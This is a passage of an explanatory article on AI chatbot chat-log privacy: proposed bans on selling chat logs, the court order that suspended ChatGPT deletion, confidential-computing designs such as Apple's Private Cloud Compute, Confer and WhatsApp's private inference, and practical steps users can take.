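Under the bill, users could sue for $5,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. The bill would also count every violation as an injury, which should help users who can't show a financial loss. Federal judges would still decide for themselves whether the harm was concrete enough for a lawsuit in federal court.

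The bill's definition of selling is broader than California's. It includes making data available to a third party, so a user wouldn't have to show that Meta gave the provider anything in return for a chat title. It also has no exception for mergers, so, read literally, it would stop a failing company from selling its chat database along with its other assets. A buyer could probably avoid the ban by buying the company's shares, because the same company would still hold the chats. 23andMe's sale of a subsidiary shows that this can work in bankruptcy too.

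The advertising ban goes further than a promise not to sell. It would end ChatGPT's ads in their present form and stop Meta from using AI chats to pick ads for Instagram.

Other parts of the bill are weaker than they look. Its term "chat log" covers what the user enters and what the chatbot produces, but may not cover everything the provider infers in between. Zweifel-Keegan warns in *A view from DC* that rules about inputs and outputs could miss some of the risks, because chatbots also store hidden reasoning and searchable summaries of past chats. The bill also lets providers pass data to companies that process it for them, but doesn't specify the contract terms that California requires. The ten-year limit would not affect Anthropic, which keeps chats for at most five years under its 2025 training terms.

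### What lawmakers have done so far

Utah already has a narrow law of this kind. Since May 2025 it has barred companies that offer mental health chatbots from selling or sharing what Utah users type, with a few exceptions. The law mostly doesn't cover general chatbots like ChatGPT, even though people also talk to them about their mental health.

Other proposals are broader. Future of Privacy Forum's March overview, *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026), found some state bills that would ban selling chat logs or using people's input for advertising. It lists Florida, New York and Utah among the states with proposed limits on sharing. The Keystone's *Do AI chatbots sell user data?* (2025) reports that two Democratic lawmakers in Pennsylvania announced a bill in October 2025 that would bar chatbot companies from sharing user information with third parties. The lawmakers also wanted chatbots either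 to disclose when they were promoting a product or not to promote products at all.

Bills often change while legislatures debate them, so a ban in the first draft may not be in the final version. Gluck and Fryc (2026) update their *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* every Thursday and record advertising restrictions separately from limits on collecting and sharing data.

The proposals in Congress focus on children. The CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) would ban targeted ads that use minors' data and require family accounts with parental controls. The ban would not stop companies from using adults' chats for advertising.

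*The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, argues that the bill would make adults hand over identifying information to prove their age. This is a serious problem for a privacy measure, because it would attach a verified identity to chats that some people now write without an account. The foundation also objects that the bill would fix one product design in law. Companies that depend on ads can add OpenAI's argument that advertising pays for free access.

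Industry groups have also sued over earlier technology laws, and the First Amendment is a real obstacle. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing, partly because others could still obtain the records for other purposes. A ban on selling chats to anyone should be easier to defend than one aimed only at marketers, so the People-First bill's sale ban looks safer than its advertising ban. Even EPIC, which supports regulation, told Maryland lawmakers that their chatbot bill, H.B. 952, needed changes to lower the risk that a court would strike it down. EPIC also said the bill lacked concrete protections for users.

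### A bankruptcy bill for DNA

After 23andMe's bankruptcy, U.S. Senators John Cornyn, Amy Klobuchar and Chuck Grassley introduced the *Don't Sell My DNA Act* (2025). The bill would add genetic information to the Bankruptcy Code's definition of personally identifiable information. According to TMCA's *23andMe Sparks Lawmaker Race to Protect Genetic Data in Bankruptcy*, it would also require that customers be notified and actively consent before a sale, and that the estate destroy any genetic data it didn't sell.

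The Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren (2026) was still promoting a House version of the Don't Sell My DNA Act in March, but PolicyRisk's *Don't Sell My DNA Act* page listed the Senate bill as only "introduced" in August 2026.

The bill doesn't cover chats, but Congress could use the same method for them. Adding chat logs to the definition would settle whether it covers a conversation without a name or email address. Requiring consent would matter even more, because most users never answer consent requests, and the company would have to delete the chats of anyone who didn't answer.

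Gotberg (2025), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, identified the main drawback of banning sales of personal data in bankruptcy. Distressed companies that couldn't use the data profitably would lose the protections that help them sell it at a good price. That would hurt creditors, and it might not help users if the company sold the data privately, without a judge or ombudsman. A ban would work better if it also covered sales outside bankruptcy.

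### Deletion, and how a court suspended it

If a provider deletes chats quickly, a buyer or bankruptcy trustee gets only the most recent ones. OpenAI normally erases a ChatGPT chat from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it, and temporary chats have a similar limit.

In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep and set aside output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, which suspended deletion for most ChatGPT users. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to preserve evidence of how ChatGPT used their articles. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* reports that OpenAI asked the court to reconsider or narrow the order, and that the court refused within days.

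The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. If a Plus subscriber had deleted a chat about her divorce that June, it would have disappeared from her account, but OpenAI would have kept a copy. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt. The order didn't affect zero-retention customers either, because OpenAI had never stored their chats.

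Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving output from accounts linked to almost 90 websites the publishers had named. OpenAI said only a small legal and security team could open the stored data.

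The publishers also wanted to see chats. *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) reports that on January 5, 2026, a judge upheld orders that OpenAI produce a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had fought this, but a user whose chat was in the sample might not care much whether it was sold or disclosed under a court order.

Deleting data can also get a company into trouble. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) describes the publishers' July 2026 request that the court punish OpenAI for withholding evidence. Their accusations included deleting ChatGPT logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A provider facing a lawsuit may therefore prefer to keep too much data. Deletion is still worth doing, since most chats never become evidence, but it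 is less dependable than never storing the chats.

Deletion also doesn't remove copies that trackers have already sent to third parties. Temporary modes may protect users better. Jazlan and colleagues tested seven and found no conversation data going to third parties.

### How can a provider answer a chat it can't read?

Messaging apps such as Signal encrypt a message so that only the sender and recipient can read it. Chatbot prompts are harder to protect because the model needs readable text to produce an answer, so an ordinary provider's servers decrypt every prompt. As Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* points out, researchers generally can't check such a provider's claim that it doesn't log certain data, and a software update could start logging the data by accident.

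Confidential computing processes the text inside sealed hardware, in memory that the operator isn't supposed to be able to read. Suppose Mira asks her iPhone about the lump under her arm, and the phone sends the question to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for requests that are too demanding for the phone:

1. Before the server accepts questions, its security hardware computes a checksum of its software. Any change to the software would change the checksum.
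2. The server sends the phone this checksum and an encryption key, with proof from the hardware that both are genuine. This step is called attestation.
3. The phone looks for the checksum in a public log of Apple's software. If it isn't there, the phone sends nothing.
4. The phone encrypts Mira's question so that only servers it has checked can open it. Apple's other machines pass it along without being able to read it, and a relay run by another company hides her IP address.
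5. The server decrypts the question, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. Apple's staff can't log in to it remotely, and it has no general tool for recording what it processes.

*Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes a similar exchange for ordinary Nvidia hardware. The user's computer and the server agree on a temporary key and mark each message so that an attacker can't record and resend it.

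Apple keeps nothing after the reply, but most chatbot users want a history. A service can store one safely by encrypting it with a key that only the user has. Confer, a chatbot from Signal's creator Moxie Marlinspike, combines this with sealed hardware. It derives the key from the user's passkey, a sign-in credential that replaces a password, so it can't open the chats it stores. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the service was still running in November and that Marlinspike says he can't read its users' chats.

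Lumo, from the Swiss company Proton, uses only part of this design. Proton says that it keeps no logs and that only the user's device can decrypt saved chats. Prompts travel to Lumo's servers encrypted, but the servers have to decrypt them to answer. *Implement TEE-Based Confidential Computing for Lumo Inference*, a user's request on Proton's feedback site, objects that this exposes the text to anyone who has access to the servers while they do so. A future owner of Proton couldn't read old Lumo chats, but it could start recording new ones. The nonprofit Proton Foundation owns the company, which makes an unwelcome sale less likely.

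### What outsiders can check, and what they must trust

Apple promises to publish the software for every version of Private Cloud Compute within 90 days of listing it in the log. Researchers can inspect that software, and Apple can't quietly remove an entry. To start storing prompts, Apple would have to release software that does so, and experts could find it. Most users would have to rely on those experts, who might not see the software until weeks after it went into use.

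Users also have to trust the hardware. Apple originally used only its own chips and data centers, but in June 2026 its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run on Google's cloud with Intel and Nvidia chips. Apple still controls the software and lists the machines in a public-style ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed. For the most sensitive components, it requires proof from at least two independent vendors. But more companies are now involved, and Apple was still phasing in the full protections over the summer.

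Mistakes in the details of Meta's system for WhatsApp could have exposed users' messages. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit that found 28 problems before launch, eight of them serious. In one, the server loaded a settings file after computing its own checksum, so the checksum didn't cover the file. A Meta insider could have used the file to add software that copied every message, and users' phones would still have accepted the server as genuine. Another problem would have let an attacker who broke into a server once reuse its proof of identity on a fake server indefinitely.

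Meta fixed 16 of the problems before launch, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones, explaining why. Trail of Bits concluded that sealed hardware can protect AI chats if developers are careful enough. It also found that outsiders still couldn't fully reproduce Meta's software to check it, and that the chips didn't fully withstand advanced physical attacks.

Critics think these weaknesses are more fundamental. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a blog by a supporter of the technology, argues that researchers find more flaws every year and that attestation doesn't work at scale, though it praises Apple's design. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg considers the foundations shaky, especially when the possible attacker is Meta. Meta keeps the servers in its own buildings, so it could tamper with them more easily than most attackers could.

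That objection is strong if one user has a secret worth a great deal of effort, but weaker if the concern is Meta selling chats in bulk. With an ordinary chatbot, Meta would only have to copy a database. Here, it would have to defeat its own protections on many servers, keep the engineers quiet and find a buyer who didn't ask where the data came from.

Sealed servers protect best against a buyer or bankruptcy trustee who obtains the stored files without the user's key. They don't stop trackers in the app or on the web page, where the text has to be readable. A new owner could also release an app update that copies old chats as soon as the user unlocks them.

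### What users and providers give up

*Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments* found that a simple setup made the model take 1.87 times as long to answer. Better engineering can reduce the delay, and for now the price is more noticeable. At launch, Confer limited free users to 20 messages a day and charged $35 a month for unlimited use, according to Particle's *Signal Founder Moxie Marlinspike Launches Confer, a Privacy-First AI Chat Service*.

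Larger companies can spread the cost. In May 2026, Meta introduced Incognito Chat for its assistant on WhatsApp. Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026) reports that it uses the technology Trail of Bits examined. Incognito Chat handled only text at launch and doesn't save conversations. Barczentewicz notes in *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat* that the design makes it harder to personalize ads and to run safety checks that rely on human reviewers.

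The better argument against making every chatbot private is safety, because a provider that can't read chats is less able to notice someone planning an attack. Marlinspike replies that companies should monitor their models for bad tendencies instead of scoring everything users do. This could catch a model that is too willing to help, but it wouldn't identify the person asking.

Anthropic has studied confidential computing with the research company Pattern Labs. Their paper covers protecting the model as well as users' data, so providers have a reason of their own to adopt the technology. Marlinspike thinks the big labs could build a private service, but says neither ChatGPT nor Claude is one today.

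Running a model on one's own device avoids most of these questions because the model's developer never receives the chat and so can't reuse, transfer or sell it. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) considers this less worrying than sending text to a company's server. The user has to choose an app without trackers and protect the device herself, though. She also needs a fairly powerful computer, and the models that fit on one are weaker than those in data centers.

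### What a user can do today

These steps run from the one that survives the most events to the one that survives the fewest:

1. **Keep the most sensitive questions on your own device.** A local model in an app that doesn't send data out survives all four events. So does leaving a detail out of a chat altogether.
2. **Use a service that can't read your chats.** Confer's saved chats should survive a revised policy, an acquisition and a bankruptcy. Lumo's should too, but its new prompts depend more on Proton keeping its word. Neither design rules out a tracker in the app.
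3. **Use temporary chats, and delete old chats and memories.** This leaves little for a new policy or owner to reach, unless a court has suspended deletion. Memories need separate attention, because ChatGPT can keep one after the user deletes the chat it came from. It is best not to wait for bad news about the company, since a failing provider may stop processing requests.
4. **Opt out of sharing and turn on Global Privacy Control.** This limits some advertising disclosures, and in California a buyer has to honor an earlier opt-out. It doesn't stop the provider from transferring the chats in a sale or bankruptcy.
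5. **Refuse optional cookies and block trackers.** This helps only with tracker leaks, and only with some of them, because a provider's own servers can forward data where a browser can't see it.

Saving a dated copy of the privacy policy gives a user evidence of what the provider promised when she wrote her chats, which she may need if the policy later changes. It doesn't prevent any of the four events.
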